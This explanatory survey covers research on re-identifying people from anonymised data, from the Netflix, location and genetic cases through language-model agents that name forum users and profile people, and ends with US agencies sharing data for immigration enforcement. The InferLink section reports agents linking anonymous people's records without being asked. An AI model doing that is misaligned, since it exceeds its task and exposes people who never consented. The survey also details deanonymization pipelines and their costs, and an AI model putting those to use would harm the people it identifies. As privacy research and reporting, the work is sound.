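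Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of subscribers, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were accurate to within three days. Without any dates, an attacker could still pick out 84% from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if two of the eight were wrong.

In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file itself, with errors added. In a far smaller test with outside data, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database (IMDb) users with the Netflix file and found convincing matches for two. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 for the other, while the gap was no more than 2 for nearly all the rest. Nobody confirmed either match, although gaps that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The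 researchers acknowledged that the test does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find in the Netflix file.

A few phone apps can also single someone out. In *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018), five apps chosen at random from a person's phone singled out 46% of people in a group of 1 million, but only 32% in a group of 3.5 million. When the researchers chose the apps as an attacker would, the figures were 97% and 93%. Enlarging the group protected people much less against deliberately chosen apps than against random ones.

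Location data are as revealing. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone records that placed each of 1.5 million people near an antenna at a given hour. Four of these points, chosen at random, were enough to distinguish about 95% of the people from everyone else in the data. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes this as 95% accuracy in de-identifying users. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* more accurately describes it as telling people apart, since the study showed that the traces were different but did not attach a name to any of them.

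Four location points should be enough to single out most people even in a dataset covering a whole country. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* supports this with a geometrical argument. The share of people who are unique falls as a dataset grows, but more and more slowly, so a straight line that continues the slope measured near 1 million people must stay below the true curve. At 20 million people, that line is at 73% for four points and 90% for five, so the true shares should be at least that high.

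### How accuracy falls as the crowd grows

Most experiments use small groups, but an attacker may have to search a whole country. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) provides a formula for extrapolating from small groups to large populations. The formula predicts correctness, κ (kappa), the share of people a method identifies correctly among n candidates.

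The formula is based on grouping people who share the same description. Someone guessing at random within a group of three is right a third of the time, so making one guess for each of the three people gives one correct guess on average. The same is true of a group of any size. Correctness is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of people, so predicting it requires predicting how many groups there will be.

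For this, Rocher and colleagues use a statistical model called a Pitman–Yor process, in which people arrive one at a time. If n people have already formed K groups, the next person has a description nobody has had before with probability (α + dK)/(n + α). The two numbers α and d control how quickly new descriptions run out. Dividing the expected number of groups by n gives the law:

κ(n) = (1/(n·d)) × [Γ(1+α)·Γ(n+d+α) / (Γ(d+α)·Γ(n+α)) − α]

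Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The researchers replace α and d with two quantities that are easier to interpret. The entropy, h, is the average amount of information in the known facts. The second quantity, γ (gamma), describes how much of the population has rare descriptions. It ranges from −1, when all descriptions are equally common, to 1, when many are rare. To make a forecast, an analyst measures correctness at two or more group sizes, finds the h and γ that fit best, and uses them to calculate κ for a larger n.

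For example, suppose a method correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The law predicts about 21% for a group of 10,000. A simpler case shows why the drop is so steep. If there were only about 2,150 possible descriptions, all equally common, the method would correctly identify 98%, 80% and 21% of people in groups of those sizes. Nearly all the descriptions would occur in the group of 10,000, and the method could identify on average only one person per description, or about 21% of the group.

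Methods that do equally well in a small test can therefore perform very differently in a large population. In the data Rocher and colleagues examined, recognising authors by their writing style and recognising faces were similarly accurate among 100 people, but the accuracy of the writing-style method fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. The law predicts that one face-recognition system would still correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph of each, among all 7.53 billion faces in the world.

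That last number is uncertain because the forecasts become less accurate as they extend to larger groups. When the researchers checked forecasts for groups ten times larger than the test group, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition. For groups 1,000 times larger, the errors were 29 and 23 points. The face forecast extends a test on 1 million faces to a group about 7,500 times larger. The law also assumes that the person is among the candidates, which an attacker may not know.

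Even so, the two-parameter model improves on the old rule of thumb that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth. That rule is based on 2 to the power of 33 being about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. It works only if all descriptions are equally common, and they seldom are. Across 400 datasets, predictions from entropy alone had a typical error of about 19 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the two-parameter model when it had the full data.

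### From a unique record to a name

A unique record has no name on it. To attach one, an attacker needs auxiliary data that contain the name, cover the right person and agree with the record. Each of these requirements reduces the number of people the attacker can identify.

Sweeney's team tested this directly on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who publish their DNA and medical details. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of these, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variants of first names as correct. The 42% is well below Golle's 63%, although the volunteers were not a random sample of Americans.

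The success rate also depends on who is counted. Those 241 people are 42% of the volunteers who gave all three facts, but only 21% of those the team reviewed. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting several rates. In that test, people acting as intruders tried to identify users in an anonymised collection of web searches. The researchers divided the number of successes by the number of short search sessions, by the number of matches the intruders proposed, and by the number of people the intruders targeted. The last rate includes every failed attempt to find a person, which a list of successful matches leaves out.

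With location data, the gap between being unique in a dataset and being named is wider. The survey *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes how the researcher John Krumm tried to find drivers' homes from two months of their movements and look up the addresses in a telephone directory. His best method named 9 of 172 drivers, or 5%. In another experiment, researchers ran seven leading attacks on real movement data, and the best re-identified about 20% of people. Some attacks did better on other data, and one reached 45%. All these results are far below 95%, partly because real auxiliary data are incomplete and often come from a different period. Better directories and matching can narrow that gap, even though the traces are no more unique.

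Everyone's genome is unique, apart from those of identical twins. Most people have never put theirs in a public database, but they can still be identified through relatives who have. In 2018, Erlich and colleagues took the genetic data of an anonymous woman from a research study and searched GEDmatch, a site where people upload their DNA to find relatives. The matches with her relatives led to her surname, according to *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*. The usual method is to build a family tree from such matches and then use age, sex and location to narrow the tree down to one person.

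A database that covers 2% of a population can provide a third cousin or closer match for nearly anyone. For example, if a person has 200 third cousins and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them is there is 0.98 to the power of 200, or under 2%. These searches work because genealogy sites compare far more of the genome than traditional police databases do, and so detect much more distant relationships.

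*The law of genetic privacy* describes how police also used this technique to identify the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, by tracing a fourth cousin. A forensics company then reportedly submitted samples from 100 other cases to GEDmatch and found close matches in 20. Such a search can identify people who never uploaded anything, so refusing to take part gives little protection.

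### How often attacks succeed

Demonstrations show that re-identification is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it works. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people, six of them on health data. The average success rate was 26% (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%) across all the attacks and 34% (0% to 74%) for those on health data. These intervals are so wide that we can learn very little from the averages.

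Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data de-identified to an existing standard. One was a British test on census records. The other tested Safe Harbor, a rule under the US health privacy law HIPAA that requires publishers to remove 18 kinds of identifiers. In that test, the attackers correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

The number of possible combinations explains much of this result. Safe Harbor removes birth dates but keeps the year of birth, and it keeps the first three digits of a ZIP code only where they cover more than 20,000 people. Even in the smallest permitted area, 20,000 people share about 180 combinations of age and sex, an average of about 110 people per combination. Weld's record would have failed the standard because it included his full birth date and ZIP code. In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum made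 the same complaint about the Netflix and Personal Genome Project cases, saying the publishers had barely de-identified the data.

The review's authors had an interest in the answer. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) later disclosed that all of them consulted on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics. That is a reason to check their reasoning, but it does not change the count. A more serious weakness is that the evidence for Safe Harbor came from a single experiment, using the methods and public data of around 2010. More than a decade later, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relied on the same 0.013% figure.

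Published attacks are also unrepresentative, because researchers have little reason to publish failed attempts and criminals who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. They calculated that a plausible number of unpublished studies could move their average substantially in either direction.

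Attacks continued after the review. In 2016, journalists re-identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans. That year, the Australian health department also published medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified some of them within weeks. *Risks to Patient Privacy* reports that patients were re-identified in statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont. It also notes that most states follow only a version of Safe Harbor, so a low re-identification rate under the full rule may not apply to the data they publish.

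The critics are right that replacing exact dates and small areas with broad ones prevents the kind of match that exposed Weld, and that nobody should quote 87% or 99.98% as the chance that an attacker will name someone. But their best evidence concerns records with few useful details left. Browsing histories, film ratings and location traces contain thousands of details, any of which an attacker might know, so removing a fixed list of fields does not make them safe. Medical records can have the same problem, because Safe Harbor allows publishers to keep diagnosis codes, year of birth, sex and ethnicity. Rocher and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these can single out patients in genomic studies. To name such a patient, an attacker still has to find those diagnoses next to a name, perhaps in a news report or a fundraising appeal.

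## What do language models add to matching?

Linkage programs compare fields that two datasets share. The clinic list and the town register share three columns, and the Netflix file and IMDb share film titles, ratings and dates. Most of what people write online isn't organized into columns. A forum account may hold ten years of comments about work, children and a broken boiler, and a program such as Splink can't use them until someone turns them into facts it can compare. A skilled investigator can do that by hand, but it may take hours per account, so few accounts were worth the effort.

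Language models can now infer personal details from ordinary text. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that a model could infer a writer's location, occupation and income. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from that research. A blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn and about the price of "34d" at the shop, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Drivers make hook turns in central Melbourne to keep clear of the trams, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990. The blogger is therefore probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50, although she never says so.

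Inferred facts like these work as quasi-identifiers. A matcher can compare them with other records, but they do not identify anyone on their own, since Melbourne has many thousands of women of that age. Putting a name to the account also requires finding candidates and deciding whether the best one matches closely enough.

### From a profile to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of identifying people from their posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing whatever would lead straight to the person, such as their name, web addresses and software projects, but keeping employers, interests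 and colleagues' names. An agent then used the summary to search the web for the user.

The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Among 25 people who posted in academic forums, it named 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on their CVs, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. Many people in the second group wrote about general software topics without mentioning an employer or a project, so the agent had less to search for. At the same price per attempt, each correct name in that group would cost $4 to $16.

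An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody outside the search company can separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Its mix of right and wrong answers also can't be adjusted, though an attacker may prefer to name fewer people with more certainty. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches profiles across two fixed collections.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

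The second system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile of the facts in them.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can compare these lists very quickly, and it keeps the closest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A cheap language model picks the likeliest candidate from the shortlist, or none. A more capable model then examines that one pair in detail.
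4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

This is close to the design of ordinary record linkage, except that neither file needs any fields. The embedding search replaces blocking, and the model's judgement replaces the sum of match weights.

In the main test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Grok 4.1 Fast picked from the 100 closest candidates, and GPT-5.2 checked the pick. For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the classical Netflix attack, reducing each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities, and giving rare attributes more weight.

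| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Embedding search is good at producing a shortlist but poor at distinguishing correct top candidates from wrong ones. Without the reasoning stage, an attacker who can tolerate one error in ten gets about half the possible recall, and one who can tolerate only one in a hundred gets almost none.

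The 45.1% figure is uncertain, since recall was 33.0% in a separate analysis in the same paper, also with 89,000 candidates and 99% precision. The 0.1% for the classical attack calls for even more caution, because the Netflix method was designed for film ratings and ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people here. It failed at fitting a career into 332 categories, even though a language model extracted the attributes from the Hacker News posts. A program built by specialists for this task would probably have done better, so the gap between 0.1% and 45.1% overstates what language models add to the best older methods.

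### Larger crowds and thinner evidence

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6% over the same range. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the full system's results, with N for the number of candidates:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log10(N)

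Recall therefore falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. If that trend continues, recall would be 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. The second figure extrapolates beyond the data by a factor of more than 1,000. When Rocher and colleagues extrapolated their own scaling law by a factor of 1,000, the typical error was over 20 points, so the 27% is little more than a guess.

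Film discussions gave the system far less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who wrote about films in both the largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of comments as separate accounts. A model turned the comments into film reviews, and the system matched the accounts using only those reviews. It correctly matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, while the classical attack matched none at 99%.

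Nearly half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places, and one film is rarely enough to tell two people apart. Among users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places, recall was 48.1% at 90% precision and 17.0% at 99%. The original Netflix attack also needed several films per person, and better reasoning has not changed that.

People reveal much more when they write about all kinds of topics. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, leaving a year's gap so that the system could not match the halves by shared news events. The system had to link 5,000 earlier halves to the right ones among 10,000 later halves, and it linked about a third of them at 99% precision. The task resembles linking someone's abandoned account to their new one. Extrapolating the results to a million candidates gives about 35% recall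 at 90% precision, but the extrapolation rests on only three pool sizes, and Lermen and colleagues warn of large margins of error.

In all these tests, every person had a true match among the candidates, which real attackers can rarely count on. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. That result would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match, but they tested the system on only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

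### The Netflix and AOL releases again

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose agents one of the older, tabular attacks, the Netflix task. They drew 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix file. For each target, they copied two to eight ratings, then changed half of the copied ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agents received plain-language instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. They could run code but not search the web.

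| Ratings known | Classical program | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The lower figure for the classical program comes from a version that ignored dates more than 14 days apart, and the higher one from a version that allowed 21. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days, and it reduces GPT-5's lead with two ratings from 23 points to 19. Some of that lead may also come from the scoring, which rewards guessing because it doesn't penalise wrong answers, whereas the classical method has a rule against naming a match when two candidates have similar scores.

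With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical program, and its results varied widely between the three samples of subscribers. It often failed to narrow several candidates down to one where GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them. With four or more ratings, all the methods found more than 90% of people, so the agents added little accuracy. But they made the attack easier to carry out, since nobody had to design a matching formula.

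The second historical case used search histories that AOL, an internet company, released without names in 2006. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for themselves, then chose 40 that repeatedly covered the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers accepted 10 after checking them against public records. One person's searches pointed to a specialised profession, some local institutions and a particular kind of venue, and only one person in the public records matched them all.

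The researchers picked the 40 search histories because they looked promising, so those 10 don't imply a 25% success rate for search histories in general. No one has a list of the right answers, either. In a similar test on chatbot conversations, the researchers could check the results because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. The agent correctly named one member.

### Links that nobody asked for

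People usually re-identify someone on purpose, but an agent may do it while working on something else. To measure how often this happens, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. In one example, the user asks whether customers who write product reviews also spend more over time. The agent needs both tables to answer, but it does not need to name an anonymous reviewer.

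Given two tables about personal traits and habits with one person in common, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. GPT-5 did so in 3 of 20. The researchers then changed the request, first asking for anyone who appeared in both tables and then giving a specific target. The table shows how often each model made the link, averaged over three types of data.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
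|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 was clearly able to make the links, so its low figure for ordinary analysis reflects its tendencies rather than its ability. InferLink as a whole also measures tendencies, specifically whether an agent will produce an identity that its user never wanted and may not be allowed to have. Combination uplift from the AI would be close to zero, because a spreadsheet can easily match tables of ten rows.

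The setting encourages linking, because every task needs both tables and comparing their rows is a natural way to start. But the tasks rarely required a link. When the researchers told Claude 4.5 not to make links, its score on the ordinary tasks fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

### The same interviews, four times

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. In four studies since then, researchers have tried to identify the interviewees. These studies, two of which share an author, are the closest thing to a repeated experiment.

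Li (2026) reported the first test, on the 125 interviews of scientists, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. A model found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. The agent reported high confidence in seven matches. Li compared the transcripts and papers by hand and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A paper often has several authors, so a match may only narrow down who the interviewee was, but some of the matches were theses, which have one author.

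Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That addresses consent to publication, but it is still unclear what participants expected, because the script for the general workforce had assured people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

Ko and colleagues also confirmed six scientists, though nobody can tell whether they are the same six. Lermen and colleagues searched for 33 scientists and accepted nine of the eleven names their agent proposed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4%, requiring the same person to come up in at least three of four runs.

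None of the four studies could check its matches against the participants' true identities. A careful reader can rule out a match when the details conflict, as Lermen and colleagues did twice, but two scientists in the same laboratory may fit a transcript equally well. Repeating a search four times catches random errors but not those the model makes every time. The results consistently show that a small share of participants are easy to find. For example, the six scientists Li matched account for 25% of the transcripts with publications, but 5% of all the scientists.

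Wen and Li dealt with the missing answers by creating their own interviews. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves in a question-and-answer forum on Reddit and linked to public pages about their work. A model then wrote an invented interview for each person, describing employers and publications without naming them. Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of these people. For six of the combinations that could search the web, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct.

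On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, even though actors may be more famous. A university, a research field and a list of publications usually point to one professor, while a whole cast shares a film credit.

### Starting from a name

Someone who already knows a person's name may want to find out more about them. Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer that starts with a name and an affiliation and compiles a profile from public sources. It searches the web, discards results that look irrelevant or add nothing new, and reads the rest. Before adding a fact to the profile, it checks that the page is about the right person. It then uses the new facts to plan the next search, and looks for conclusions that follow only from combining several sources.

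The first test covered 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues compared the agent with ordinary chatbots and human experts.

| Method | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
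| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The headline claim is that an agent can build profiles with over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3. However, the cost figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o met the speed and accuracy figures but refused to help in 30% of cases. The profiles were cheap with either model. GPT-4o found about nine times as many facts inside the agent as it did with a simple web search. Since the model was the same in both cases, much of the gain came from the agent's repeated searching and checking.

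Accuracy here means that the facts were true and concerned the right person. In the first test, human reviewers checked each fact and removed duplicates. In a second, stronger test, thirty volunteers of different ages and occupations let the agent, running on GPT-4.1, profile them and then judged the results themselves. They confirmed 92% of the facts, an average of 68 per person, and each search took about six minutes. The agent was less reliable with photographs, 60% of which were authentic and showed the right person. Neither test could measure what the agent missed, because nobody had a complete list of what was public.

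One volunteer's profile illustrates the mosaic effect. The agent followed a link from the person's home page to a social media account about hobbies. Weekday posts came from cafes around a workplace in one city and weekend posts came from another city, with reviews of expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these posts to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all three.

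### Search or memory

A model may recognise someone because its training data included text about them. In that case, a test of matching partly measures memory, and the results may be a poor guide to how well the model matches people who do not appear in that data.

Memory played almost no part in Chen and colleagues' results, since GPT-4o got no facts right without web access. Newer models relied on it much more. When Wen and Li switched off web search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still identified 15% to 28% of the people behind the invented interviews. With search on, these models' first query often already contained the right name.

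Lermen and colleagues suspect that their models had seen Hacker News and Reddit in training, though probably not LinkedIn. They argue that memory alone cannot explain the results, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. More recent evidence weakens that argument. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author without web access, other writing samples or a list of candidates. For Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. Longer reasoning can evidently help a model retrieve faint memories as well as weigh evidence.

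Desai and colleagues also found that Fable 5.2 could identify the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model cannot have memorised the answers and must have connected each review to the reviewer's published work. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

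Training has already combined the datasets used in such an attack, because the model learned from everything the person had posted under a name or a pseudonym, so the attacker doesn't have to join them. The attacker would still have to connect a username to a legal identity, but the attack could reveal that a public account and a secret one belong to the same person.

### Who was in the tests

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so they mention employers, conferences and projects freely, and those details remain after the link is removed. Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves to the public, and half of Chen and colleagues' main participants were scholars, who leave long public records. The success rates for these groups probably overstate how often matching would work on people who take care with a pseudonym.

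Lermen and colleagues accept this about recall but argue that their rate of wrong guesses should hold for real accounts. Even if it does, precision would fall along with recall. If the web agent again made 25 mistakes on 338 users, but these users were more guarded and it named only 45 of them correctly, its precision would be 64%, down from 90%.

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), an earlier study of a different population, found much less danger when it tested language models on anonymised Swiss court decisions. The models often identified people from anonymised Wikipedia articles, but even the best struggled with the court decisions, and the researchers judged the risk minimal in the vast majority of cases. This is probably because most people who go to court have no public page describing the same events. Better models would not help where no matching data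 exist, but they can find obscure data that older models would have missed, so a result from 2023 gives limited reassurance about current agents.

The models in the main experiments are also out of date. Lermen and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, Ko and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and a Gemini agent, and Chen and colleagues used still older systems. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 have since appeared. Models have improved quickly where researchers have compared generations. Fable 5.2 achieved 31% on Reddit comments, nearly double the 17% that Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, achieved on the same task.

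No one appears to have published a rerun of the Hacker News test with these newer models. Lermen and colleagues reasonably withheld their code and data to avoid helping attackers, but this makes the test difficult to repeat exactly. The interviews and Wen and Li's synthetic test support the general finding that agents can identify some people from free text, but they do not confirm the 67% or 45.1% figures.

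### Cheaper or more capable?

A patient person could have done what the models did in most of these tasks. Lermen and colleagues say the same of their own system, which relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. The human experts in Chen and colleagues' study made no mistakes, and they would presumably have found more than 15 facts with a few more hours.

The size of the combination uplift therefore depends on whether the comparison holds working time fixed. A language model may add little if an investigator can spend a week on one Hacker News user. But covering all 338 users at three hours each would take the investigator about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, and the agent did it for at most $1,352. Where the older attacks had suitable tables, as with four or more Netflix ratings, a language model mainly saves the skilled work of designing the method.

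Recognising an author from one unpublished text looks like a new ability. Desai and colleagues did not test people on the task, and a specialist may well recognise a close colleague's reviews, but no human reader knows the habits of thousands of reviewers and Reddit users. So far the ability works only on people who have written a lot in public. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. To identify an unknown writer, an attacker still has to find auxiliary data, though language models have made the search easier.

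## What can be done with joined data that could not be done before?

Joined data makes several things possible besides putting a name to a forum account. The invented town can illustrate the main types if we assume that its register also lists addresses and that someone has bought location data from residents' phones.

- Naming attaches an identity to a record, as when the register reveals that the epilepsy patient is Ruth Adler.
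- Locating finds a known person. The register tells a debt collector where Adler lives, and the phone data could tell a stalker where she is this afternoon.
- Inferring a hidden trait produces a fact that no dataset records. If Adler's phone spends every Sunday morning at the same church, her religion is easy to guess.
- Finding every member of a group starts from a trait, such as epilepsy, and ends with a list of names and addresses.
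- Covering a whole population means doing any of these for everyone at once.

Long before computers, an investigator could do most of this for one person by following them or asking their neighbours. In the government and military cases below, ordinary record matching was enough to do it for thousands of people. AI played a larger part in the criminal cases.

### Tax, health and immigration records in the United States

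In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to share unclassified records with each other. The stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud, but agencies soon shared records for immigration enforcement as well.

In the best-documented transfer, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wanted current addresses for about 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had addresses from tax returns, but no list of people to deport. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS gave ICE 47,289 last known addresses, or 3.7% of those it had asked for. Nine in ten came from finding taxpayers whose first name, last name and taxpayer number exactly matched ICE's records.

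That match did not need AI. Comparing names and government numbers is easier than linking birth and marriage records, as Newcombe and colleagues did in 1959. The main obstacle was a law Congress passed after the Watergate scandal that restricted the sharing of tax information.

The courts have ruled differently on the agreement between the two agencies and on how the IRS carried it out. In February 2026, Edwards (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, found the agreement probably lawful, since the statute lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a proper request. In September, another panel of the same court upheld an order against the IRS's procedure. Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that ICE only had to enter a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, although the law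 requires an actual address. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE except in strict compliance with the governing statute (*Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). A Massachusetts court has also barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. The government appealed the Massachusetts ruling, and at an October 2026 hearing the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. These cases establish that the IRS disclosed confidential addresses on a large scale, but not how many arrests followed.

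The next source was Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which holds home addresses, birth dates and immigration status. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE these details about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January, the officials sent far more, including a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE then passed the data to Palantir, a data-analysis company.

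Chhabria paused the sharing in May, and ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July, the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent it again and that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the original. An ICE official could not promise that the agency had found every version. Palantir did not immediately respond when Joffe-Block asked whether it had deleted its copy.

The limits on ICE's use of Medicaid data remain unsettled. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that Judge Chhabria has told 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of the injunction. By contrast, Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* describes a ruling that let HHS proceed with a plan to share aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits challenging the plan had not shown irreparable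 harm.

Palantir's ELITE tool uses addresses like these to show ICE officers a map of people they might deport, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. An internal guide described in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* lists the health department among the tool's data sources. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir also has a $30 million contract for a platform to track immigrants' movements, and that neither the company nor DHS answered questions about how ICE uses ELITE.

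A map lets officers locate one person and also look for places where many possible targets live. ICE uses ELITE to look for such places, according to earlier reporting by 404 Media. The evidence supports several data transfers between agencies and a tool that draws on some of the results. This is narrower than the claim made by EFF, a digital rights group, which quoted the reporting as the first evidence that the government was consolidating its data into one searchable, AI-driven system.

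Language models have a small part in ELITE, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. They extract addresses from arrest records and warrants, which have no consistent format, and officers review the results. DHS concluded that this use of AI was not "high-impact". That may be a fair judgement of the address extraction, but it is a poor guide to the impact of the whole tool, because the map and the dossiers would be just as useful to ICE if clerks had typed in every address.

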